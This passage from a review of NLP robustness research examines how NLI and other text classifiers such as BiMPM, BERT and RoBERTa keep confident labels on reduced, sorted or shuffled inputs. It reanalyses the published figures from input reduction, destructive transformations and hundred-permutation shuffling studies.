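The reduction then goes as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the full pair and note its label.
2. Compute the importance of every word left in the hypothesis.
3. Delete the least important word and run the classifier again.
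4. If the label is the same, return to step 2. If it has changed, put the word back and stop.

This simple version can stop too early, because deleting the least important word may change the predicted label when deleting the second least important would not. Feng and colleagues therefore added beam search, which follows several partly reduced versions at once and considers up to five of the least important words at each step. The premise stays intact. The procedure preserves the classifier's own label, whether or not it is correct, so accuracy on the reduced pairs necessarily equals accuracy on the originals.

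### What remained of the hypotheses

The NLI model was BiMPM, a 2017 network that compares the two texts with recurrent layers. It uses pretrained word embeddings but is not itself a pretrained language model. It was 85.71% accurate on SNLI's validation set.

In one pair, the premise is "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". BiMPM correctly output contradiction with a confidence of 0.977. After input reduction deleted every word of the hypothesis except "dancing", BiMPM still output contradiction, with a confidence of 0.706. The deleted words included "two man", the part that conflicts with the premise. "Dancing" also occurs in the premise, so a reader forced to choose would probably pick entailment, as would a classifier that relied on word overlap.

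The average reduced hypothesis had 1.50 words. Confidence in the original label was only slightly lower than before, so the drop in the "dancing" example is larger than usual. Other examples from SNLI vary in how much sense they make:

| Premise | Hypothesis | What remained | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man in a black shirt is playing a guitar. | The man is wearing a blue shirt. | blue | Contradiction |
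| A man in a white shirt has his mouth open and is adjusting dials. | A man is sleeping. | sleeping | Contradiction |
| A tan dog jumping over a red and blue toy | A dog playing | dog | Entailment |
| Trucks racing | There are vehicles. | are | Entailment |

Chance alone could produce remnants this short, because only three labels are possible and input reduction searches for inputs that keep the original one. For example, "Two man is dancing on the street" has seven words. If a classifier labeled single words at random, the probability that at least one of the seven would get the original label is $1 - (2/3)^7$, or about 94%. The classifier's high confidence on the remnants is more informative than their length. However, input reduction cannot measure how often a classifier keeps its label on meaningless text in general, because it selects texts for which the label stays the same. Alphabetical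 sorting, which Gupta and colleagues used later, avoids this problem because it does not depend on the classifier's output.

### Whether people could still label the pairs

Feng and colleagues sampled 200 examples per task that the model had labeled correctly. One group of crowd workers labeled the originals and another labeled the reduced versions. Workers also saw each original and chose which of two shortened versions they preferred. One version came from input reduction, and the other came from deleting words at random until the same number remained.

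| Correct label | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on reduced pairs | Preferred input reduction to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% | 42.3% |
| Neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| Contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% | 49.9% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the reduced examples lack the information to support any label. The results support this well only for entailment, where accuracy fell below the one third expected from guessing. For neutral pairs, accuracy was already low and barely fell. For contradictions, it stayed far above one third, which is unsurprising when the words left include ones like "blue" and the premise describes a black shirt.

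Workers who could not understand a remnant may have chosen "neutral" by default, which would raise the accuracy on neutral examples without any understanding. But this cannot fully explain the results, because the three accuracies add up to 141%. If the workers' answers had been unrelated to the correct labels, the sum would have been about 100%, whichever label they favored. The average accuracy was 47%, compared with 69% on the original examples and 33% for guessing, so the remnants had lost most of their useful information but not all of it.

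The nearly even split in preferences suggests that input reduction left words no more meaningful than random deletion would have. It does not show that both versions were meaningless, since random deletion can also leave a meaningful word such as "sleeping".

### Rubbish examples

To explain the high confidence, Feng and colleagues turned to research on images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, discuss "rubbish class" examples, which are inputs that a person would assign to none of the classes. They gave a classifier of handwritten digits 10,000 images of random noise. For 98.35% of them, it assigned one digit a probability above 0.5, and its average confidence in those cases was 92.8%. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for such images and found unrecognizable ones that networks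 labeled with 99.99% confidence.

The softmax function is only part of the cause. When Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, the network could have rejected all ten, yet it still accepted at least one digit for 68% of the noise images. They argue that neural networks behave much like linear functions, which give more extreme scores the farther an input lies from the training data.

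Reduced hypotheses largely fit the definition of rubbish examples, but they arise differently from noise. Noise lies far from anything in the training data, while input reduction starts from a valid sentence and can make it meaningless by deleting a single word. The argument about distance also applies less naturally to a one-word hypothesis, which adds fewer terms to a sum of word weights. Deleting the words that contribute least to a label's score, or that lower it, would keep the score high without any extreme values.

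Feng and colleagues attribute the results mainly to training that does nothing to lower models' confidence on invalid input, rather than to annotation artifacts. They also checked whether too much training was the cause by repeating input reduction on versions of DrQA, a model that answers questions about a passage, that were saved after each pass through the training data. Earlier versions gave similar results, so stopping sooner would not have solved the problem. They therefore trained models to have high entropy on reduced inputs.

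### Why highlighted words can mislead

Many tools explain a prediction by coloring each word according to its importance. In one example for DrQA, the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" and the passage gives the practice sites of two teams. Input reduction deleted "Broncos" first because it had the lowest importance. Without that word, no reader could tell which team the question was about, but DrQA gave the same answer with about the same confidence. A color map of the full question would have revealed this fault by leaving "Broncos" unmarked.

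Other faults appear only after several deletions. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, deleting one other word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. In a network that does more than add up word weights, each deletion can change the importance of all the remaining words, and a color map of the full sentence does not show this.

Redundancy causes a similar problem. Suppose a film review contains two words of praise, each enough for a positive label. Deleting either one barely changes the prediction, so both seem unimportant. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) suggests that redundancy is one reason popular explanation methods failed its tests on transformers, the type of network that includes BERT. Another possible reason is that models stay confident on stripped inputs, as Feng and colleagues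 found.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) raises a more basic objection. Ordinary training includes no sentences with most of their words missing, so a model's output for them partly depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. Importance scores rely on those outputs, but people who look at a color map expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

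In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned BERT-base on SNLI and searched for small sets of tokens (words or parts of words), between 5% and 50% of each sentence pair, that preserved the model's confidence. With the best search method, confidence in the original label was on average 1.65 percentage points higher on these fragments than on the full pairs. Picking the best of many random fragments did almost as well, at 1.54 points. When they trained BERT on both full pairs and fragments, its confidence was 14.16 points lower on the best fragments than on the full pairs. Convincing fragments were therefore easy to find for the first model partly because it had never trained on fragments.

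*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) found image classifiers that made confident predictions with 95% of an image masked. But *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) reports a search that found a set of pixels supporting a randomly chosen label with over 90% confidence, for every image and label tried. If a search can find a fragment to support any label, the fragment that supports the original label need not be what the model relied on. Likewise, "dancing" need not be the reason BiMPM labeled the full sentence a contradiction.

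### Reduced inputs from one model in another

Feng and colleagues also took SNLI examples that had been reduced using BiMPM, 50 for each label, and ran them through a different network, the Decomposable Attention Model. It output the same label as BiMPM for 122 of the 150 examples (81.3%). Agreement by chance would be about a third.

The remnants are therefore not just oddities of BiMPM. One explanation, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is that models trained on the same data learn similar functions, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers altered images of digits to mislead a deep network, then gave them to a much simpler linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Links between words and labels in NLI training data would have the same effect, since both NLI networks could learn that "sleeping" goes with contradiction.

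Some of the agreement may also be legitimate, because people could still label many of the contradictions. A fairer baseline than chance would be how often the two networks agree on randomly shortened hypotheses, which Feng and colleagues did not report. Without it, the 81.3% shows that the networks respond alike to fragments, but not whether they agree more often on the fragments input reduction finds than on random ones.

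### Input reduction on pretrained transformers

BERT and its successors were better calibrated than older networks, but BERT still usually became more confident when most of a question's words were deleted. *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and DuBois, 2020) tested this on questions about a passage rather than on NLI. On SQuAD, the average question shrank from 11.54 tokens to 2.32 for BERT-base and 2.65 for XLNet-large, compared with 2.04 for DrQA. BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original in 85% of cases. The most common reduced question was an empty one, at 40%. People gave the exact answer to 82.3% of the original questions, but to only 32.0% of BERT's reduced ones and 17.0% of randomly shortened ones.

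The remnants were also fairly stable. Two BERT models trained from different random starting points produced reduced questions with an average overlap of 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for random deletion. This limits how much the accidents that Hase and colleagues describe can explain. For models trained on other datasets, reduced questions closed 46.6% of the performance gap between randomly shortened and full questions. Longpre and colleagues conclude that neither poor calibration nor the quirks of one dataset explain the phenomenon well, and that the remnants may contain useful signals that people cannot interpret. However, question datasets can share shallow cues. "Who" and "when" were among the most common remnants, and either word narrows the possible answers in any dataset.

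There is less evidence for pretrained transformers on NLI. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) applied input reduction to BERT-base on SNLI, but shortened the premise instead of the hypothesis. They did not report how long the reduced premises were or how confident BERT was on them, and did not test whether people could label them. Stop words, which are common function words such as "the", made up 16.0% of the remaining words. They then merged BERT with a small second network that had almost no effect on the predictions but produced large gradients for stop words. The merged model gave the same label as the original 98% of the time, but the share of stop words in its reduced premises rose to 63.1%. A developer could use this trick to hide what a model relies on from methods that use gradients, but not from methods that delete each word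 and measure the change.

Reduced text sometimes still makes sense. In *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019), BERT judged a review's sentiment toward a particular feature of a product or service. Most of the reduced reviews the paper discusses still made sense, partly because the procedure always kept the words that named the feature.

Large language models can also produce output with the same content after much of the prompt is deleted, at least when the prompt contains solved examples. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports that an automatic search removed 65.3% of the characters on average while preserving the content of the output. The average was 85.8% for Llama-3.3-70B and 51.7% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. These figures alone do not show that the models responded to meaningless text, because human readers could also do without much of an ordinary text.

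## Nine ways of making an input meaningless

Measuring how often a classifier keeps its label on meaningless text requires fixed rules that alter every pair in a test set regardless of the classifier's output, unlike input reduction. Gupta and colleagues devised nine such rules and tested them on RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned separately on five datasets. Two were MNLI and SNLI. The others were QQP and MRPC, which contain pairs of questions or sentences that may be paraphrases, and SST-2, which contains film reviews to classify as positive or negative.

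### What makes a transformation destructive

A destructive transformation is a function $\pi$ that turns an input $x$ into one with no correct label. The result is still a pair of strings, so the classifier can still process it. Applying $\pi$ to an existing test set produces a set of invalid inputs, so nobody has to write or label new examples. Making one text of a pair meaningless is enough, and in their NLI experiments Gupta and colleagues changed only the hypothesis.

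They also claim that applying two destructive transformations in a row is always destructive, which is not quite right, because reversing the words of a sentence twice restores it. This error does not affect their results, but it shows that whether a transformation destroys meaning depends on the text it is applied to. "A dog playing", one of the SNLI hypotheses in the previous section, is already in alphabetical order, so sorting its words leaves it unchanged. The definition gives no mechanical way to check whether a label still applies to $\pi(x)$, so they had to ask people.

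### The nine rules

Sort, Reverse, Shuffle and CopySort reorder or copy words. Drop, Repeat, Replace and CopyOne first rank the tokens by importance. They use much the same gradient approximation as Feng and colleagues, but compute it from the training loss. Drop, Repeat and Replace treat the lower-ranked half of the tokens as unimportant. PBSMT generates a new hypothesis by statistical translation.

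| Rule | What it does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | Puts the words in alphabetical order | The men are experts when it comes to electronics. | are comes electronics experts it men the to when |
| Reverse | Reverses the order of the words | The men are experts when it comes to electronics. | electronics to comes it when experts are men the |
| Shuffle | Puts the words in random order | There is no clear beginning and end, it's a continuous cycle. | , beginning end no there clear 's continuous is a it and cycle |
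| CopySort | Replaces the second text with the sorted words of the first | How do I find out what operating system I have on my Macbook? | ? do find have how i i macbook my on operating out system what |
| Drop | Deletes the less important half of the tokens | A by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchise. | a–n won do to franchise |
| Repeat | Overwrites the less important half with one of the most important tokens | How do I find out what operating system I have? | out out i find out what out out i find? |
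| Replace | Overwrites the less important half with random tokens | The men are experts when it comes to electronics. | the best are ora suit can comes to beans |
| CopyOne | Replaces the second text with the most important token of the first | Trucks racing | trucks |
| PBSMT | Generates a new hypothesis from the premise | There is no clear beginning and end, it's a continuous cycle. | The relationship of this is not a thing in the beginning |

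The Reverse and CopyOne results are constructed illustrations; the others come from Gupta and colleagues. They present the Replace example only as "gradient based", but five of its ten tokens (counting the full stop) are new, as Replace would produce. The ranking can also be odd, since "the", "are", "comes", "to" and the full stop survived here while "men", "experts" and "electronics" counted as unimportant.

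Shuffle repeats the shuffling until no two neighboring words of the original are still next to each other in the same order. This prevents fragments such as "continuous cycle" from surviving by chance.

PBSMT stands for phrase-based statistical machine translation, a technique that predates neural translation. It learns from paired texts which phrases in one language tend to correspond to which phrases in the other. Gupta and colleagues trained one system for each label, with premises in place of the foreign text and hypotheses in place of the translations. For an entailment pair, they fed the premise to the system trained only on entailment pairs. Because these systems had little training data, their output was usually ungrammatical and often off topic. Gupta and colleagues aimed to preserve the links between phrases and labels in text that otherwise makes no sense.

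### Whether people could make sense of the results

In the first human test, three crowd workers marked each sentence as valid or invalid, and the majority decided. "Invalid" meant incomprehensible and therefore meaningless. The sample contained 100 sentences from each rule and 900 unaltered ones. The table shows the share they judged invalid, next to the share of pairs for which RoBERTa kept its label. For CopySort and CopyOne, marked with an asterisk, the last two columns instead show how often RoBERTa output entailment.

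| Rule | Judged invalid by people | Agreement on MNLI | Agreement on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.8% | – | – |
| Sort | 94.1% | 79.1% | 82.6% |
| Reverse | 95.6% | 76.9% | 75.1% |
| Shuffle | 94.2% | 79.4% | 81.1% |
| CopySort* | 95.4% | 90.5% | 81.3% |
| Drop | 85.8% | 69.4% | 72.7% |
| Repeat | 100% | 49.7% | 68.5% |
| Replace | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.9% |
| CopyOne* | 100% | 80.4% | 83.7% |
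| PBSMT | 79.9% | 57.0% | 65.6% |
| Guessing | – | 33.3% | 33.3% |

People clearly found most of these sentences incomprehensible. But they judged each sentence without the premise that a classifier also receives, and a sentence that means nothing by itself may mean something next to a premise. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) distinguishes pure nonsense from merely anomalous text by generating a context in which someone might use the text. A premise is such a context. For example, "sleeping" is hardly a valid sentence, but it reads naturally as a contradiction of a premise about a man adjusting dials.

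The second human test deals with this problem. Crowd workers labeled 450 altered NLI pairs, 50 for each rule, after being told to reconstruct the text as well as they could. They chose the correct label for 35% of these pairs, compared with 77% of unaltered ones. With 450 pairs, the sampling error is about two percentage points, so 35% is indistinguishable from guessing.

CopySort and CopyOne discard the original hypothesis, which makes the original label impossible to recover for 100 of the 450 pairs. Excluding those pairs would barely change the workers' accuracy. If the workers got a third of the 100 right by luck, they got 35.5% of the other 350 right.

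### How often RoBERTa kept its label, and how confidently

Sorting the hypothesis changed RoBERTa's label for only about one in five MNLI pairs. Gupta and colleagues report that its average confidence was 94.9% on the sorted pairs, compared with 98.3% on the originals. The drop is small, but the implied error rate rose from 1.7% to 5.1%. Across all nine rules, average confidence was 94.6% on MNLI and 92.5% on SNLI. A classifier that handled invalid inputs as Gupta and colleagues recommend would have an average confidence near 33% on both datasets.

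In some cases the confidence went up. RoBERTa gave entailment a probability of 99.48% for the hypothesis about the continuous cycle and 99.60% for the shuffled version. In the paraphrase task, it was 99.53% confident that the two questions about operating systems meant the same thing, and 99.98% confident after Repeat turned one of them into "out out i find out what out out i find?"

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, independently found much the same. They fine-tuned BERT-based classifiers on many of the tasks in GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes MNLI, and shuffled the input words at random. Between 75% and 90% of the correct predictions stayed the same. For NLI, they attribute this to the word-by-word similarity of the two texts, which shuffling does not affect.

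Removing or replacing words changed RoBERTa's label more often than reordering them. On MNLI, RoBERTa kept its original label for between 77% and 79% of inputs under the three rules that reorder the hypothesis, 69% under Drop, 63% under Replace and 50% under Repeat. Drop changed more labels than a complete reshuffle, even though it keeps the remaining tokens in order. A classifier that relies on single words and on overlap with the premise would behave this way, because reordering preserves those cues and Drop removes some of them.

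Much newer models show the same contrast on a very different task. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) had language models extract answers to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from written reasoning that had been altered. Accuracy was between 62% and 90% when the words of the reasoning were in random order, but below 3% when they were replaced with random words.

Gupta and colleagues note that agreement under the gradient-guided rules and PBSMT was higher on SNLI than on MNLI. This is true on average, but Replace is an exception, with 51.9% on SNLI and 63.0% on MNLI. They take the lower PBSMT figure on MNLI as a sign that the MNLI classifier relies less on phrases that give away the label. That fits the weaker hypothesis-only results on MNLI.

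### Eleven models with different architectures and training

To find out whether the problem was specific to RoBERTa, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned or trained ten other models on MNLI. The table gives the average agreement over the nine rules, from lowest to highest.

| Model | Pretraining task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Predicting hidden words; judging whether one passage follows another | 67.1% |
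| ALBERT-base | Predicting hidden words; judging the order of two passages | 67.6% |
| SpanBERT-base | Predicting hidden stretches of text | 67.6% |
| ELECTRA-base | Detecting replaced words | 68.8% |
| BERT-large | Same as BERT-base | 69.0% |
| BART-base | Restoring hidden stretches of text and the order of shuffled sentences | 70.0% |
| XLNet-base | Predicting words in varying orders | 70.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | Predicting hidden words | 71.7% |
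| RoBERTa-large | Same as RoBERTa-base | 73.5% |
| ESIM with GloVe | None apart from the word vectors | 73.5% |
| ESIM with ELMo | Predicting the next word | 75.8% |

All eleven fall within nine percentage points of each other, far above chance. ELECTRA's high agreement after fine-tuning is perhaps the most surprising, because its pretraining consists of detecting words that have been swapped for others. That training might be expected to help it recognize "ora suit can" as odd.

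The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa each kept about two points more of their labels than the base versions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that larger models do not respond better to invalid inputs, and the table is consistent with this. However, the difference is small, and higher agreement need not mean a worse model, because agreement would also rise if a larger model could work out more of the original sentence from its jumbled words.

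ESIM with GloVe is the most informative comparison. ESIM is a recurrent network, which processes the words of a sentence one after another, so word order is built into it. GloVe gives each word a fixed list of numbers, computed from how often words occur near each other in a large collection of text. This model is not a transformer and had no language-model pretraining, yet its agreement was as high as RoBERTa-large's. The effect therefore requires neither a transformer nor language-model pretraining, and building word order into a network does not prevent it.

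All eleven models share MNLI as training data, a training objective that always requires one of three labels, and the same test. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) argue that insensitivity to word order comes mainly from a shortage of NLI examples in which sentence structure decides the label, and less from limitations of the pretrained model. The ESIM result fits this explanation, since a model without pretraining would be affected by the same shortage. Gupta and colleagues also blame the data, specifically its spurious correlations, and point out that classifiers trained only on shuffled text do almost as well on normal text. But comparing architectures cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the objective, because all eleven models share both.

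The comparison also includes no models from after 2020. *Word Form Matters* (2025) points out that this line of work focused on models pretrained to fill in hidden words and did not cover large generative models.

### How much the rules themselves decide

The gradient-guided rules make an unchanged label more likely because they keep the tokens that most affect the classifier's prediction. Measuring this effect would require deleting or overwriting a random half of the tokens instead. The main result does not depend on it, since Sort, Reverse and Shuffle do not use the gradient ranking and produced higher agreement than Drop, Replace or Repeat.

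The figures for the two copying rules, CopySort and CopyOne, show how often RoBERTa output entailment, the label that word overlap tends to trigger. Unlike the other rules, these two discard the original hypothesis, so Gupta and colleagues had no reason to compare the new label with the old one. For CopySort, however, entailment is arguably the right answer. Its hypothesis is the premise with the words reordered, and every sentence entails itself, so a reader who could restore the order would always choose entailment. Applied to the premise "Trucks racing", the rule produces "racing trucks", which is meaningful and follows from the premise. The 90.5% entailment rate for CopySort on MNLI is therefore weak evidence of a fault.

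CopyOne is similar in NLI, where someone forced to choose a label for the single word "trucks" would probably also pick entailment. In the paraphrase task, "no" would be a sensible answer because a single word is not a paraphrase of a whole sentence, but RoBERTa output "yes" for 98.9% of the QQP pairs and all of the MRPC pairs. Leaving out both copying rules lowers the average agreement only from 71.7% to 67.8% on MNLI and from 73.6% to 71.1% on SNLI.

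One weakness of PBSMT is that workers judged about a fifth of its sentences valid, and the classifier may have had good reason to keep its label for those. If the same share was valid on MNLI and RoBERTa kept its label for every valid sentence, it would still have kept its label for 46% of the invalid ones, which is above chance but not by much.

The other, more basic weakness is that the rule uses the correct label to choose which of the three translation systems writes the hypothesis. The definition requires a function of the input alone, so the rule does not meet it. The rule also leaves some information about the label in the text, since a classifier could in principle find the label by recognizing which system wrote the hypothesis. PBSMT is therefore a reasonable test of whether a classifier picks up phrases associated with a label, but a poor test of how it treats text that carries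 no information.

The comparison with people also needs adjusting. Gupta and colleagues compare human accuracy of 35% with model agreement of around 70%, but accuracy is measured against the correct label and agreement against the model's own earlier label, which may have been wrong. RoBERTa kept its label on 79.1% of the sorted pairs, and it had mislabeled 12.7% of the unaltered MNLI pairs. Even if it kept every wrong label, at least 79.1 − 12.7 = 66.4% of its labels for the sorted pairs must have been correct. The same calculation gives an average of at least 55% for the seven rules that do not copy. The gap between the model and the crowd workers is therefore smaller than it first appears, but still large.

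### Whether shuffled words still determine the label

A classifier that labels two thirds of the sorted pairs correctly must still be getting information from them, and word cues are one source. The words may also largely determine what the original sentence was, in which case the input is hard to read but not strictly meaningless.

Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, tested this with a program that restores word order. It begins with the words in random order, cuts the sentence in three to five places and rearranges the pieces. If GPT-2, a language model from 2019, assigns the new order a higher probability, the program keeps it and repeats the procedure until it finds no further improvement. They fine-tuned BERT-base on normal MNLI pairs, then tested it on three versions of the validation set:

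| Word order | BERT's accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% |
| Random | 65.5% |
| Restored by the program | 79.4% |

The program restored each sentence separately, so it could not use the premise to work out the word order of the hypothesis. Restoring the order still recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy. Shuffled sentences therefore keep most of the information BERT needs to label a pair, though BERT cannot extract all of it without help. The 18-point drop also shows that BERT depends somewhat on word order, which is easy to overlook when agreement scores are nearly 80%.

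Three native speakers compared 250 restored Wikipedia sentences with the originals and rated more than half of those with fewer than 20 words as similar or identical in meaning. Capital letters may have helped the program find the first word, a clue that Gupta and colleagues' lowercase examples lack. The experiment shows that the shuffled words contain information about their original order, but not that BERT or RoBERTa restores that order internally.

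If classifiers do benefit from recoverable order, they should keep their label more often when the words leave little doubt about it. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, checked this prediction. "Sam throws the rock" is easy to recover from its words, because rocks do not throw people. "Sam beats John" is not, because John might equally well have beaten Sam. They trained a language model to put scrambled sentences back in order, and it restored 94.8% of sentences of the first kind but only 50.6% of the second. For a sentence $s$ and a scrambled version $t$, they then measured how much the scrambled words reveal about the original:

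$$\text{pmi}(s;t) = \log_2 \frac{q(s \mid t)}{p(s)}$$

Here $q(s \mid t)$ is the probability the reordering model assigns to the original sentence given the scrambled words, and $p(s)$ is the probability an ordinary language model assigns to it without them. A high value means that the words largely determine their order.

Chen and colleagues compared this measure with RoBERTa's behavior on seven tasks with two possible answers, counting only examples that RoBERTa had labeled correctly in normal order. RoBERTa kept its label more often when the order was easier to recover. The estimated effect was 1.87, with an uncertainty interval from −0.09 to 3.67, which just includes zero. The results varied widely between tasks. RoBERTa almost always kept its label on film reviews, however hard the order was to recover, but on RTE, the small NLI dataset with two labels, the rate at which it kept its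 label fell nearly to chance when the order was hard to recover. They did not test MNLI or SNLI, so this explanation remains plausible but unproven for those datasets.

The crowd workers' 35% is harder to explain if so much information survives. They may not have made the effort. Restoring a dozen jumbled words is tedious, and crowd workers did better, at 47%, on the one or two words left by input reduction. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people can understand sentences with some words out of place, though sorting all the words is a much more severe change. The human tests therefore show that ordinary readers give up on such text, but not that its words are insufficient to determine a label.

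If the original word order can be recovered after sorting, RoBERTa may be right to keep its labels, but its confidence is still too high. Suppose each pair's original label still counts as correct after sorting, so that accuracy can be compared with RoBERTa's average confidence of 94.9%. RoBERTa gave the same label after sorting to 79.1% of the MNLI pairs, and it had been wrong on 12.7% of the unaltered pairs. Its accuracy on the sorted pairs therefore cannot exceed 79.1 + 12.7 = 91.8%, and would be that high only if sorting had corrected every earlier mistake. If sorting rarely corrects a mistake, the accuracy is between 66% and 79%, which makes the confidence about 16 to 29 percentage points too high. On the unaltered pairs, confidence exceeded accuracy by 11 points.

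## One hundred random word orders for each sentence pair

Gupta and colleagues shuffled each hypothesis only once, so we can't tell from their figures whether a classifier keeps its label for nearly every word order or only for some. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) gave classifiers each sentence pair in 100 different random word orders. For 98.7% of the MNLI pairs, RoBERTa-large output the correct label for at least one of the 100. This is the paper's best-known figure from the experiment, but it is weaker evidence than others they report.

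### The shuffled pairs and three imagined models

Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned six models on MNLI pairs in normal order. For each test pair, they then shuffled the premise and the hypothesis separately, so that no word stayed in its original position. One hypothesis, "There are boats close to bars and restaurants", became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats". Its premise, also shuffled, was about boats lying within feet of fashionable bars. RoBERTa-large predicted entailment for this pair both before and after the shuffling.

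Very short sentences do not have 100 such orders, so Sinha and colleagues left out every pair with a sentence shorter than six tokens. They kept 6,655 of the 9,815 pairs in the matched half of MNLI's development set, but only 3,671 of SNLI's 9,824 test pairs. The SNLI results therefore cover only its longer sentences.

They imagined three models to compare the results with. The first always outputs "neutral", because in much of formal semantics understanding a sentence means knowing under what conditions it would be true, and a jumbled sentence has no such conditions. The second cannot interpret the jumbled text, so it guesses. The third ignores word order, so it gives every version of a pair the label it gave the original, right or wrong.

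For pair $i$ with correct label $y_i$, let $a_i$ be the share of the 100 versions that classifier $M$ labels correctly:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100} \mathbf{1}\big[M(\hat{p}_{ij}, \hat{h}_{ij}) = y_i\big]$$

Here $\hat{p}_{ij}$ and $\hat{h}_{ij}$ are the premise and hypothesis of the $j$-th version, and the bracket is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. $\Omega_{\max}$ is the share of pairs for which $a_i$ is above zero. $P^c$ is the average of $a_i$ over the pairs that the classifier labeled correctly in normal order, and $P^f$ is the average over those it labeled incorrectly. The table compares RoBERTa-large's scores on MNLI with those the imagined models would get, assuming that a third of the pairs in each group are neutral and that the model that ignores word order is as accurate as RoBERTa-large on normal pairs.

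| Model | $\Omega_{\max}$ | $P^c$ | $P^f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs "neutral" | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Guesses | almost 100% | 33% | 33% |
| Ignores word order | 90.6% | 100% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 98.7% | 70.7% | 38.3% |

The 38.3% is slightly too high for this comparison, because Sinha and colleagues define $P^f$ only over pairs with at least one correct version. Including the other pairs would lower it to between 33% and 38%.

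### Why 98.7% is weak evidence

A model that picks one of three labels at random misses the correct one with a probability of 2/3. Its chance of getting at least one of 100 versions right is therefore

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{100} \approx 1 - 2.5 \times 10^{-18}$$

Random guessing would therefore beat RoBERTa-large's 98.7%. With only ten word orders per pair, guessing would still score 98.3%. A model that completely ignored word order would score lower than both guessing and RoBERTa-large, even though it best fits the claim that classifiers are insensitive to word order.

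Sinha and colleagues write that shuffling the test pairs can raise the best accuracy on MNLI from 90.5% to 98.7%. Nobody could make use of this gain, because finding the right version requires knowing the correct label in advance, as they acknowledge when discussing ANLI. The average accuracy over all shuffled versions is a more natural measure. They do not report it, but it follows approximately from their other figures:

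$$0.906 \times 0.707 + 0.094 \times 0.383 \approx 0.68$$

Including the pairs with no correct version reduces this to no less than 67%. Shuffling therefore lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy by about 23 points. The 67% figure is close to the 65.5% that Whitammer and colleagues measured for BERT-base on randomly ordered MNLI pairs.

At the opposite extreme, the models labeled all 100 versions correctly for more than 10% of the pairs on MNLI and SNLI, and DistilBERT did so for more than 25%. This is much harder to explain by chance, because a guessing model would label all 100 versions of a given pair correctly with a probability of $(1/3)^{100}$, effectively zero.

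### What the averages and the entropy show

Unlike $\Omega_{\max}$, $P^c$ does not rise with the number of shuffled versions. A guessing model would score 33% no matter how many times the words were shuffled, so RoBERTa-large's 70.7% is evidence that it usually still predicts the correct label after shuffling. Its score is also well below the 100% that a model ignoring word order would get.

When RoBERTa-large got the original pair wrong, it switched to the correct label for at least a third of the reordered versions. A model that ignored word order would have repeated its mistake every time. One likely reason for the switches is that RoBERTa-large had scored the wrong label only slightly higher than the correct one for many of these pairs, so a small disturbance was enough to change the label.

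Among the other models, InferSent and BiLSTM are recurrent networks, and ConvNet is a convolutional network, which combines information from neighboring words. The last column gives estimates calculated as above, assuming that accuracy on normal pairs is about the same with and without the short sentences.

| Model | Accuracy in normal order | $\Omega_{\max}$ | $P^c$ | $P^f$ | Estimated accuracy when shuffled |
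|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 90.6% | 98.7% | 70.7% | 38.3% | 67–68% |
| BART-large | 90.2% | 98.9% | 68.9% | 39.3% | 66% |
| DistilBERT | 80.0% | 96.8% | 77.5% | 34.3% | 68–69% |
| BiLSTM | 66.2% | 92.5% | 80.0% | 35.1% | 62–65% |
| InferSent | 65.8% | 90.4% | 84.2% | 35.9% | 64–68% |
| ConvNet | 63.1% | 92.6% | 77.3% | 34.0% | 59–61% |

RoBERTa-large was 25 points more accurate than InferSent on normal pairs, but the two were about equally accurate on shuffled ones. Shuffling barely reduced InferSent's accuracy, so most of RoBERTa-large's advantage over the older network depended on word order. This is easy to miss from $\Omega_{\max}$ alone, because RoBERTa-large appears less sensitive to word order than InferSent on that measure.

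Sinha and colleagues found that the transformers had low entropy on the shuffled MNLI and SNLI pairs they labeled correctly, which means that one label had most of the probability. The average of 70.7% therefore did not come from only a slight preference for the correct label. BART had the lowest entropy, and DistilBERT's was similar to RoBERTa-large's, even though DistilBERT is smaller and less accurate. The older networks had higher entropy on shuffled text, but they may have been less confident on normal text too, so shuffling may not be the reason.

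These entropies cover only the versions that a model labeled correctly. Without this restriction, Gupta and colleagues found an average confidence of 94.9% on sorted hypotheses, which confirms that the transformers' confidence is generally high.

Shuffling the hypothesis alone made little difference to $\Omega_{\max}$ on MNLI and SNLI, but the models labelled more of the shuffled versions correctly, as one would expect if an intact premise still helps.

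### ANLI and Chinese

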